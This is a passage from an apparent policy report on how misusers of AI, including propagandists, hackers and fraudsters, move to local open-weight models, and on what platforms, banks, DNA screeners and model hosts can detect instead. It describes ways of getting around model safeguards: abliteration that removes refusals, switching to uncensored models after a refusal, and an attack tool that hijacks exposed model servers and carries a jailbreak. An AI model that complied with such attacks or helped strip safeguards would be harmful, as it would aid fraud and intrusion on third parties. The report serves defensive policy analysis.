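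Some propagandists have also moved to local models. According to the security company Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, CopyCop, a Russian influence network that impersonates news outlets and runs its own websites, generates text with self-hosted, uncensored models based on Meta's Llama 3 instead of relying on Western AI providers. In the full report, Recorded Future (2025) identified two uncensored versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the models CopyCop was probably using.

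Meta released that model in April 2024, well over a year before Recorded Future published its findings in September 2025. Compressed to four bits per parameter, it takes up about 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold. CopyCop seems to have lost little by using it, since Recorded Future found the network's methods broadly unchanged, with marginal improvements in its reach, resilience and credibility. A better model would have written better articles, but apparently the improvement wasn't worth the risk of attracting a provider's attention.

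Recorded Future's work also shows that outsiders can sometimes identify a local model. But they could only name likely models, and there was no account to close.

Other Russian operations have stayed with hosted services. The people promoting the International Burke Institute used ChatGPT in 2026, and the operators of "Stop News" returned to it after OpenAI had disrupted them. Free, private local models were available to both. Some operators may not know how to run a model, or may consider a ban too minor to be worth avoiding.

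### Cheap open models in cyberattacks

The most recent official evidence on hacking comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency has seen AI-driven attacks increase since September. The NCSC attributes the lower cost of these attacks largely to the combination of "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" and hacking frameworks, which are programs in which AI agents carry out much of an attack. Security professionals originally designed these frameworks to test defences. One was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

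The NCSC learns of attacks partly from the organisations that suffer them, so its account doesn't depend on AI providers detecting misuse by their customers. This makes it good evidence that attackers use open models. But the agency gave no figures for how many attackers use open models and how many use resellers, and some of those using open models may be paying a third-party host or the model's developer rather than running the model locally.

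Price helps explain why hackers would pick a weaker model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, compared open and closed models. At the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. With $1,000, an attacker could make 11 attempts with Opus or about 840 with V4-Pro.

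V4-Pro got less far in these simulated attacks. But an attacker probing hundreds of poorly defended organisations may prefer 840 mediocre attempts to 11 good ones, though one who needs to get into a particular ministry would not. The NCSC's description fits the first kind of attacker. It said none of the weaknesses these attackers exploit are new, and the frameworks are noisy and so easy to detect, at least for now.

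### Counting models that don't refuse

The number of models with their refusals removed is another sign of demand. In May 2026 the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by abliteration, a method of removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliterated models outnumbered those altered by other methods.

A tenfold rise in the number of files shows that removing refusals has become easy and popular. It is much weaker evidence of misuse, because one enthusiast can upload dozens of versions that hardly anyone downloads, and security testers and novelists also have uses for a model that never refuses. The count also doesn't depend on how many people misuse the files.

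A misuser may not need an altered model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit, in which the unaltered GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received. AISI also found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of open models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block offensive hacking when British and American government testers examined it together. If the original model complies, the number of altered copies is a poor measure of how many people are using open models for harm.

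Some altered models are also commercial products. Gizmodo reports that Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, launched a model in September 2026 that is built on GLM-5.3 and lacks many of the usual safeguards. The company advertises it for offensive hacking and security tests that other models refuse. When a company hosts such a model, its customers avoid refusals without buying hardware, but they give up the privacy of a local model.

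### What hackers leave on their computers

Evidence from attackers' own machines mostly suggests that they use hosted models instead. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, August 2026) describes a large collection of prompt logs that Cisco's security research group, Talos, gathered from computers used by hackers and other malicious actors. The logs came from tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Some users had the AI write malware, some used it to expand criminal operations, and many looked for software vulnerabilities, in some cases to claim bug bounties.

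Talos set out to study cloud-based AI and collected the logs that cloud-based tools leave behind, so its sample can't be used to estimate what proportion of hackers run local models. Many hackers might not bother to run them, because the safeguards in the hosted tools rarely stopped anyone and most users got what they wanted without any sophisticated trick. In one case a model objected to helping the operator of a denial-of-service service, which floods websites with traffic to knock them offline, but the tools already existed by then.

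After a model with safeguards refused a task, one user switched to an uncensored model, as people who worry about open weights would predict. The uncensored model completed the task. This is a direct observation of displacement, but it is only one case. It suggests that r, the share of blocked misusers in the earlier phishing calculation who carry on by other means, is above zero, but doesn't show how far above. Talos saw few such switches partly because it saw few effective refusals.

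A second set of files is less affected by how the sample was chosen. According to Lawfare, the security firm OALABS received a copy of a hacker's working directory from a compromised computer the hacker was using to launch attacks. The hacker had used two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. A local model would have left similar files in the directory, so OALABS could have found evidence of either type, but one hacker's files can't show how often misusers choose local models.

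The illicit market is broader evidence that hosted models offer misusers something that free ones don't. People steal API keys to reach hosted closed models, or pay resellers who may cheat them or infect their computers, even though they could download an open model for free. The NCSC mentions open models and illegal resellers together as the cheap options, so the two probably compete for the same customers.

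Despite the bias in the record, the provider reports show that competent spies don't always choose local models. GTG-1002 and GTG-20006, the Chinese and Russian espionage groups that Anthropic exposed, used Claude even though they had strong reasons to hide and probably had the means to run large models privately. These two cases are not evidence of how many other groups chose local models.

Some people use both hosted and local models, as the consultant to Mali's intelligence service did. It makes sense to use the most capable model for a short, difficult stage of the work, and a local one for the part that has to run for years without anyone else switching it off.

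### Months behind

The most obvious reason to prefer a hosted model is that the best models are hosted. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by taking an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier.

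When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, the gap was 64 days. It has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until a better open model comes out. Estimates made when an open model is released are therefore smaller than later ones, and researchers have used both methods.

For hacking, the research group Epoch AI found a longer gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an index that combines several cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3, the best open model in October, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The best closed models had reached 171. Epoch AI advises caution because some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

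AISI put the gap in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI compared release dates, while Epoch AI counted back from October. Counting from the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August would shorten Epoch AI's figure to about five months, within AISI's range. The gap's apparent widening between July and October is therefore mostly due to the difference in method.

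| Estimate | Open-weight model | Closed model with a similar score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days at release, 93 days by December 3 |
| General ability, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About six months at release |
| Hacking, CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About four months at release |
| Hacking, AISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks, Opus 4.5 on long attacks | Four months on short tasks, almost seven on long attacks |
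| Hacking, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | Six to seven months by October |

CAISI's results show that open models don't always lag further in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI estimated in May that open models had lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January.

The months-long gap between open and closed models affects only some misusers' choices. Once an open model is good enough for a task, a misuser has little reason to accept a provider's scrutiny in exchange for a better closed one. For CopyCop, a model from 2024 was good enough. A hacker attacking well-defended networks still has reason to want a better model, because every improvement may open up targets that were previously too hard. In the joint government tests, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models in offensive hacking.

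However, local models are becoming good enough for a growing part of hacking, and even a model half a year behind the leading ones can do serious damage. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had already fixed the flaws, but the fixes had not yet reached users.

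The benchmarks also overstate what a misuser gives up by going local, because they usually measure what a closed model can do rather than what its provider lets the public do with it. A hacker who can't get past Claude Fable 5's filters is choosing between the best open model and the older model that answers in Fable's place, and the gap between those two is smaller than six or seven months. Better filters could therefore push more hackers towards open models, even if open and closed models improved at the same rate. The filters would still help, since those hackers would be using a less capable model than the unfiltered Fable.

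### Hardware, habit and fear

Running a top open model privately takes expensive equipment. Even at four bits per parameter, GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters occupy about 377 gigabytes, more than four 80-gigabyte data-centre processors can hold. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack with GLM-5.2, a similar model, costs $46. If a suitable server cost $100,000, an invented figure, a hacker could pay Z.AI for more than 2,100 such attacks before the server became cheaper, even ignoring its electricity. Few hackers would buy a server to save money, so those who do probably want secrecy.

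A hacker can get some of that secrecy more cheaply by renting processors by the hour from a cloud company, which has the customer's account details but wouldn't normally read requests to a model the customer manages. Running a smaller model on a home computer costs even less and is entirely private, but the model is less capable.

Irene Solaiman, the head of global policy at Hugging Face, has argued that people confuse whether a model is available with whether they can use it. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) points out that a very large open model may be too expensive for most people to run, including most people who would do harm. Anyone can easily use a chatbot with a text box. She gives the example of the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel in Las Vegas on January 1, 2025, after discussing his plans with ChatGPT. When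 she polled the audience at an AI event, far fewer people had run a language model themselves than had used one through an app.

Hugging Face distributes open models, so it has an interest in this argument, but the known cases of individual violence support it. The Tumbler Ridge attacker and the Florida man who threatened his former girlfriend both used ChatGPT, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second account after a ban rather than turning to a local model. Both cases came to light through an investigation or through OpenAI, so the bias in the record applies here too. But police who search a suspect's computer after an attack could also find a local model, so a long series of such cases is a little less likely to stay hidden.

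Fear of exposure, by contrast, pushes misusers toward local models, and it pushes harder when they have more to lose. A fraudster who loses a ChatGPT account loses a few dollars and a little time. A person who makes sexual images of children could go to prison if a provider reports them. A government spy is in between, because foreign police can rarely arrest the spy but exposure may undo months of work. The evidence fits this ordering fairly well, since the offenders with the most to lose have moved furthest toward local models. But they also need the least capable models, so it is hard to say which reason matters more.

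### Running on a stranger's server

Some attackers avoid both hardware costs and the provider by taking over a model that somebody else runs. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec disguised as an unprotected AI service. An automated attack tool found it in the summer of 2026 and sent it a complete set of working instructions. The tool was designed to use the hijacked model to plan and carry out break-ins, steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency for up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

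The tool's possible targets included private model servers that their owners had left open to the internet, and company systems connected to paid accounts with commercial providers. The attackers gain most from the private servers, because the owner pays for the computing, the attackers stay anonymous, and no provider can ban them. A company that moved its AI in-house to protect its data may end up supplying criminals with unmonitored computing.

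If the hijacked system connects to a commercial model instead, the provider's filters still apply, but its investigators may attribute the activity to a legitimate customer, much as they do with a stolen key. The attackers evidently expected to encounter commercial models, because their instructions included a jailbreak, which they would have needed less if they were relying only on open models with few safeguards.

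Symantec's decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. These figures don't give the number of attackers, because most requests came from people or programs that were only looking for exposed models, trying stolen keys or searching for configuration files, and attackers can rotate addresses. A decoy also can't show how many real servers attackers have hijacked. But Symantec's does prove that someone can see misuse of privately run models, since the owner of a hijacked server could read every request, as Symantec did, if they looked.

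### Which harms have moved

The move to local models is furthest along for synthetic images of child abuse. Tighter monitoring by hosted providers can still catch careless offenders and stop new ones from finding an easy tool, but it can't cover local models, which are the main source of the images.

Influence operations could switch to local models whenever they liked, as CopyCop did. Small models write well enough for fake news sites, so a provider that bans a propagandist mostly takes away convenience. When an operation leaves a hosted service, the larger loss may be that investigators can no longer see its drafts, plans and status reports.

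Hackers are shifting towards open models, though not necessarily towards running them locally. Attackers who go after large numbers of weak targets already have cheap models that work well for them. More ambitious groups have still been using closed models, but they will have less reason to if open models stay only a few months behind. They could switch quickly, because a group that has automated its work around one model may only have to connect the same software to another.

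There is little direct evidence that scammers have left hosted services. The Cambodian romance scammers, for example, used ChatGPT. But the lack of evidence means less for fraud than for any other misuse, because writing a convincing message takes so little model capability that a scammer could already do it unnoticed on a laptop.

Nobody has documented a case of someone using a local model to prepare a biological attack. Such attempts are presumably so rare that there might be none to find, even if everyone who made one preferred a local model. The strict biology filters on hosted models give a would-be attacker a stronger reason to leave them than a propagandist or scammer has. At present, the amateurs who most need help are the least likely to be able to set up a very large model, but a smaller model that matched today's best would remove that obstacle.

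## Whether platforms, email providers and payment networks can take over detection

A local model's output often has to pass through other companies' systems. A scam email goes through an email provider, a fake commentator needs an account on a social network, and stolen money has to arrive in a bank account. These companies mostly judge behaviour, such as how many messages a sender has just sent or how quickly money leaves an account. Those signals don't depend on whether a person, a hosted model or a local model wrote the text, so they remain available after a developer publishes a model's weights.

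### What an email provider checks

An email provider first checks where a message came from. The SPF standard lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. With DKIM, another standard, the sending server signs each message so that the receiver can check which domain it came from. These standards make it hard to forge an address at a real bank, but a fraudster can register a new domain and send mail that passes both checks. The provider therefore also considers the domain's reputation and any sudden jump in the volume of mail it sends. It can also open links and attachments on an isolated machine to see what they do.

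A fraud campaign on June 1, 2026 got past several of these checks. According to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026), it reached more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in under three hours. The emails came from a properly authenticated Slovak domain through Amazon's bulk-email service and had no malicious links or attachments. In some, the sender posed as a sales executive and asked for a list of customers' unpaid bills. In others, the sender posed as the chief executive and asked payroll staff to send the salary to a new bank account.

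The campaign still left patterns that a filter could find. A script built every message the same way, and replies went to a few domains with names resembling those of real email services. Microsoft attributes the campaign's scale to this automation and doesn't mention a language model.

Better writing would have added little to this type of fraud, known as business email compromise. About nine in ten opening messages are bland, such as "Are you at your desk?", and the request for money comes later. Such a message contains nothing for a filter to flag, and a hosted model would have no reason to refuse to write it.

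Many phishers also depend on shared services, which defenders can attack directly. In March 2026, Microsoft disrupted Tycoon2FA, which rented phishing tools to criminals. Phishing linked to the service fell from an average of 15.1 million messages a month in late 2025 to 1.2 million in June, and no other service had replaced it at that scale. Its customers evidently found switching services harder than opening another chatbot account would be. But even at its former volume, Tycoon2FA would have accounted for only about 0.6% of the roughly 7.6 billion phishing emails Microsoft detected from April to June.

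### Whether AI-written phishing gets through more often

By April 2025, AI was writing 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise messages in a large sample, according to *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) by the security company Barracuda. Researchers had calibrated their AI detector on emails sent before ChatGPT's release, which people had almost certainly written. The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than the human-written ones, but were no more urgent. Attackers seemed to be using AI to polish their English and test different wordings. The sample contained only malicious email that Barracuda had already detected, so it can't show whether AI-written messages evade detection more often.

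Direct comparisons suggest that phishing emails are harder to detect when a language model has rephrased them, at least for filters that rely on wording. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) tested Gmail's spam filter, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint on ordinary phishing emails and on versions that a language model had rephrased. All three were less accurate on the rephrased emails.

*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten phishing detectors on text written by people and by AI, and nine did worse on the AI-written text. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, the detector that did best on human writing scored 0.78 on it and 0.53 on AI writing.

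One reason for the drop in accuracy may be that AI makes honest messages more persuasive too. Human-written phishing contained more appeals to authority, friendliness and similar cues than ordinary human-written messages, but Chen and colleagues found that this difference largely disappeared in AI-written text. However, the human and AI messages came from different collections, so other differences between the collections may explain part of the drop.

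Tests of complete email services give widely varying results. Teesside University describes a trial in which Yahoo blocked 90% of 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4, while Gmail blocked 14% and Outlook 4%. These figures don't show whether the same services would have caught more emails written by people.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes the most informative experiment, which targeted 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. For employees with information online, a program searched the web for their email addresses. Small open-weight models, run locally, then summarised the results, chose a plausible sender and wrote a tailored message. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and each email cost about three cents.

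| Type of email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| One message for everyone, written by a person | 4.1% |
| One message for everyone, written by GPT-4o | 3.7% |
| Personalised by local models | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 24.2% |

AI writing made little difference when everyone received the same message. Personalisation helped, but less than the table suggests. Only people with information online received personalised emails, and groups of such people clicked on even the generic ones at rates of 3.3% to 7.6%.

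For the click test, the university let every message bypass its spam filter. When the researchers ran the emails through the filter, it flagged only one of 3,949. The test was hard, though, because the links led to a harmless training page, so a link scanner had nothing malicious to find. Czybik and colleagues point out that the attackers' reused sender names could have been a reliable signal. In a small separate trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets than the local models did, so a fraudster who avoids hosted services may still lose some quality.

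*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also attributes most of the advantage of AI-written emails to personal information from social media, and less to fluent writing. Automated judges rated between 75% and 92% of the AI-written emails as personalised, compared with 8.6% of a sample of real phishing emails. The open-weight models Llama and Gemma scored 75% and 85%, not far behind the hosted ones. These ratings don't measure how many people the emails would fool.

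Microsoft has published a much higher click rate, 54%, for automated AI phishing and calls this a 4.5-fold increase. The German result is better evidence of what cheap local models can do against a large group, but those employees had received a warning that a test was coming, so their click rate probably understates the danger to people who get no warning.

### Accounts that act together

A social network can rarely tell from one political comment whether its author is genuine, but it can look for accounts that share an internet address or device, were created at about the same time, or repeatedly post the same links within minutes of one another. Investigators used a similar clue, shared hosting, to connect the French advertising agency's fake news sites. A language model can give each fake account its own writing style, but someone still has to register the accounts and make them post.

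Registration is therefore a useful place to look for fake accounts. Microsoft reported in 2025 that bots made 90% of the 15.9 billion sign-up attempts it monitored, which suggests that automated sign-ups are common enough to be worth stopping early. But the figure isn't specific to social networks, and it counts attempts, so it doesn't show how many fake accounts survived.

Microsoft's data on Teams, its workplace chat and calling service, shows how attackers adapt. By the end of June 2026, attackers were attempting nearly ten times as many malicious calls as in mid-2025. The calls clustered in working hours and almost stopped at weekends. In phishing on Teams, the share of attackers using generic display names rose from 42% in April to 52% in June, so a filter looking for names like "IT support" would have caught fewer of them. A growing share of the calls went unanswered or ended quickly,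 which Microsoft attributes partly to its own protections.

Platforms can't rely on labels to identify AI content either. A hosted service can add a watermark or other marker to its model's output. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that people can run open-weight models without such markers, or remove any that the developer built into the weights.

Some influence operations don't need many social media accounts. CopyCop, the Russian network that uses local models, publishes on its own websites. A social network can restrict links to those sites, but only a hosting company or domain registrar can take them down.

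### Following the money

Payments offer some of the best evidence that downstream companies can reduce fraud. In Britain, scammers often persuade victims to make the bank transfer themselves, which is called authorised push payment fraud. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to refund most eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving firms share the cost.

The sending bank can notice when a customer makes an unusually large payment to someone new, and can then show a warning, delay the transfer or phone the customer. The receiving bank can look for mule accounts, which criminals use to collect and move stolen money. A new account that takes payments from several strangers and empties within minutes is suspicious, whoever wrote the messages that persuaded them to pay.

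Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) estimates that the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower in the first year of the refund rule than in 2023. That amounts to £73 million a year, compared with £44 million to £56 million in extra annual costs for payment firms. Losses fell most at the firms that previously had the highest fraud rates. Several firms said having to pay refunds had led them to invest more in prevention, especially in finding mule accounts, because receiving firms had become liable for half the refund.

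The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule, attributes the whole fall to the policy in *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*. Frontier Economics calls the policy a key driver but says it can't measure the exact effect, because the rule applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. Some fraud may also have moved to payments outside the rule, such as transfers to crypto exchanges.

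The estimate also leaves out many slow scams, because it counts only losses that victims reported within six months. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, objects that romance and investment scams are increasing. Victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average before they realise what is happening. This weakens the estimate, but it also means that a bank usually has several chances to intervene.

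Stopping a payment works much better than trying to recover the money afterwards, since sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of the claims they had to refund. The Payment Systems Regulator wants technology and telecoms companies to do more, because fraudsters use their services to find and contact victims. Those companies don't share the cost of refunds under this rule, so they have less financial reason than banks to invest in preventing fraud.

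### Why most alarms can be false

As with referrals to the police, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when fraud is rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a million messages are fraudulent, and that a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. It flags 950 fraudulent messages and 9,990 innocent ones, so fewer than 9% of its flags are correct. Blocking every flagged message would stop more than ten innocent messages for each fraudulent one.

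A second signal can help a great deal. Suppose the provider then checks the sending pattern of each flagged message, catching 90% of the remaining frauds and wrongly flagging 2% of the innocent messages.

| Stage | Frauds flagged | Innocent messages flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Both checks | 855 | About 200 | 81% |

However, 145 frauds now get through, up from 50. The calculation also assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is more likely if one of them uses a signal from outside the text, such as the age of the sender's domain. The provider can also match its response to the strength of the evidence, for example by showing a warning after one flag and blocking the message only after two.

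Another solution is to judge accounts or whole campaigns, where fraud is less rare. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* describes Project Hertha, a joint experiment with the Bank of England that used artificial data. In the training data, 0.04% of transactions and 1% of accounts were illicit. With the error rates of the first detector above, about 4% of flagged transactions would be illicit, compared with about 49% of flagged accounts.

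Project Hertha used 1.8 million simulated accounts at eight imaginary banks. Working alone, the banks found 44% of the accounts involved in money laundering. Although the payment system had less information about each account, it found 39% because it could follow money between banks. When the banks also used the payment system's findings, they identified 12% more illicit accounts than they did alone, and did 26% better on types of scheme that were new to the software.

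The project flagged 1% of accounts in every test, about the same as the proportion that were illicit. So when the banks found 44% of the illicit accounts, more than half of their flags were wrong. The BIS Innovation Hub also found that software worked best when it had learned from confirmed cases, so banks would have to keep reporting what their investigations found. Real criminals may be harder to catch than simulated ones, because they can change their methods in response.

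### Late warnings and scattered clues

Unlike an AI provider, a downstream company usually sees nothing until an attempt reaches its systems. The June email campaign lasted 164 minutes. If the fraudster sent the messages at a steady rate, a filter that detected the pattern after half an hour would already have let about 12,000 through. An email provider can still remove unread messages from inboxes, but some people will have replied by then.

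The payroll version of that fraud also shows how several companies can each hold one clue. The email provider sees thousands of similar messages but may not know that anyone has changed an employee's bank details. The employer sees a request to change one person's details but doesn't know that 42,000 organisations received similar emails. The employer's bank sees a salary going to a new account, which happens whenever someone changes banks. The receiving bank may see several people's salaries arriving in the same account, which is much more suspicious, but only after the money has moved.

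Microsoft (2026) argues in its Digital Defense Report that combining signals from email, identity systems and networks can reveal attacks that no single source would show. Microsoft sells products that do this, but the Hertha experiment supports the general point. OpenAI finds that malicious activity is seldom limited to one platform, as misusers combine AI with websites and social media accounts.

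Companies find it difficult to share clues with each other. British payment firms told Frontier Economics that real-time data sharing becomes valuable only when most firms take part, and that it can cost smaller firms more than they expect to gain. Efforts to make it compulsory have stalled. Banks struggle to share data even though they split the cost of refunds, so an email company and a foreign social network will probably find it harder still.

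### Where there is no checkpoint

Downstream detection can replace some of a provider's controls only when the misuse passes through a system that someone else watches.

| Harm | Who can intervene | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Spam and phishing | Email and messaging services | Small, personalised campaigns from new senders |
| Payment fraud | Sending and receiving banks | Slow scams and transfers outside the banks' reach |
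| Influence operations | Social networks and web hosts | Planning, and sites on hosts that don't cooperate |
| Hacking | The victim's security staff and software | Malware that its makers keep changing |
| Biological weapons | Companies that make DNA to order | Orders from suppliers that don't screen, and work that needs no order |
| Synthetic child abuse images | Platforms, if someone uploads the images | New images, and anything that stays private |
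| Stalking and surveillance | Almost nobody during the analysis | Nearly all of the model's work |

Defenders can detect hacking on the victim's own network, but an attacker can interfere. Anthropic reports that the Russian group GTG-20006 rebuilt malware that security products had detected, and that it also used malware that blocked security updates on victims' machines. Those machines wouldn't have received new instructions for recognising the malware.

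DNA synthesis screening provides a partial checkpoint for biological weapons. A company that screens compares each order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the material. Screening works the same way whether the customer learned what to order from a hosted model, a local model or a textbook. It also happens before anyone has built a weapon, so it can give a much earlier warning than most downstream detection.

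However, some suppliers don't screen orders, and screening can fail, as the MIT study with the 1918 influenza sequence showed. A buyer may also split an order among several companies so that none sees the whole sequence. Many laboratories have good reasons to study dangerous organisms, so false alarms are a problem here too. Someone who already has a pathogen may not need to order any DNA.

Screening also has to succeed every time. If each supplier catches 95% of dangerous orders, their mistakes are independent, and they don't warn one another, a buyer who tries ten suppliers has about a 40% chance that at least one will fill the order. Sharing refusals would help more than a small improvement in each company's screening, because the first refusal could alert the other nine.

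Checks for child abuse images work much better on known images than on new ones. Investigators convert each confirmed image into a digital fingerprint, a short code based on its pattern of light and dark. A platform computes the same kind of code for every upload and compares it with a list of the confirmed images' fingerprints. Similar images have similar codes, so the platform can recognise a copy even after someone has resized it or changed the colours slightly.

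A newly generated image won't match any fingerprint on the list of known images. Once investigators confirm it and add its fingerprint, platforms can catch later copies, but someone with a local model can keep making new images. Platforms can also use classifiers that judge what an image shows. These can find new material, but such images are rare among billions of ordinary photographs, so the classifiers face the same problem of false alarms, and a person may have to check what they flag.

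Platforms, email providers and payment networks cannot detect images that never leave the offender's computer. Payment companies can pressure the sites that distribute models for making such images, but have no influence over a model someone has already downloaded.

Stalking and surveillance may also send nothing to another company. A stalker could use a local model to work out someone's daily routine from public posts, and a security service could use one to search years of intercepted messages. Collecting the material sometimes leaves traces. GTG-20006 connected its own software to victims' WhatsApp accounts and copied their conversations, turning off read receipts so the victims wouldn't notice. WhatsApp might have detected the new connections. But once a spy has the messages, a local model can read and sort them without contacting WhatsApp or anyone else.

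## What model hosts, cloud companies and licences can restore

People can run a local model without anyone's permission, but they first have to get the file from somewhere. Many others rent the hardware or pay a host to run the model for them. Some of these suppliers can restore part of the control that the developer gave up. The developer's licence also still applies, at least formally.

### What Hugging Face removes

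Hugging Face's written rules are fairly strict. Its content policy, as recorded in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, bans content designed to damage or break into systems, content that attempts to generate malicious code, sexual material involving minors, and sexual content made without explicit consent. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders must also reduce the risk of their models being used to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.

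Hugging Face can remove a model or close the uploader's account. For models that users flag as high risk, it also considers milder steps, such as showing the model less prominently, asking the uploader to make it private, or making people request access. Reporting a model opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. This lets other people check the complaint, but it may also draw attention to what the model can do.

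Hugging Face's enforcement has been uneven. In early October 2026, it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that had its refusals removed and was openly marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found in November that the same uploader still offered another GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed and an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1. In the uploader's own tests, the remaining GLM-5.3 declined only 7.5% of harmful requests. Models from other uploaders also stayed up, including a GLM-5.3 derivative whose makers describe it as built for offensive cybersecurity and claim to have tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face didn't explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

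The policy is hard to apply because it depends on what a model was designed for. A model that never refuses will write malware when asked, but its maker may only have wanted it to answer questions. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the tool turns a model into nothing more than "an answering machine".

GitHub, the largest site for sharing software code, has a similar problem. It allows security tools that both attackers and defenders could use, and restricts them only in rare cases of very widespread abuse. But it bans any project designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, and judges this partly by how the project is configured and marketed. Most of the altered GLM-5.3 models would probably stay up under GitHub's rules.

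Sexual images are an easier case, since few people have an innocent reason to make a nude image from a stranger's photograph. Even so, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the watchdog AI Forensics tested nine leading image tools on Hugging Face, seven made such images from a plain request. It also reports that only 3% of tools had any moderation, a figure that must come from a sample larger than those nine. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites AI models of real people that stayed on Hugging Face for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

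### Civitai and its payment companies

Civitai, a site for sharing image and video models, had about 3 million registered users in late 2024. Most of the files on it are adapters, small add-ons that teach an existing model something new, such as one person's face. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) counted 221,304 adapters there and found that about 15% imitated particular people.

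The site had a rule against explicit deepfakes but enforced it inconsistently. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 requests in which users offered payment for models or images between October 2023 and January 2025. It confirmed that 323 were for depictions of real people, some of them explicit.

Payment companies got Civitai to do much more in 2025. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes how, under pressure from them, the site first banned several kinds of extreme sexual content, stopped people from earning money on depictions of real people and made those depictions harder to find. It lost its card processor in May anyway. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated May 22, then announced the removal of every model and image based on a real person, however innocent.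 Civitai called this a condition of continuing talks with specialist payment companies and also cited new laws in the United States and Europe.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Users had been rushing to copy them, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face that summer under names like "Test model". A separate website listed which file was which. Other users moved their models to a rival site, Tensor.Art, which soon added its own restrictions, also under pressure from payment processors.

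Roughly a tenth of the deleted models reappeared on Hugging Face. More survived than that, because people had already downloaded copies, and they probably saved the popular ones first. But some were lost, at least to the public. A member of the archiving effort told 404 Media, in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, that many thousands could not be backed up.

Payment companies have this power only over sites that need to take payments, so they have none over a free archive run by volunteers.

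### Who gives up when a model disappears

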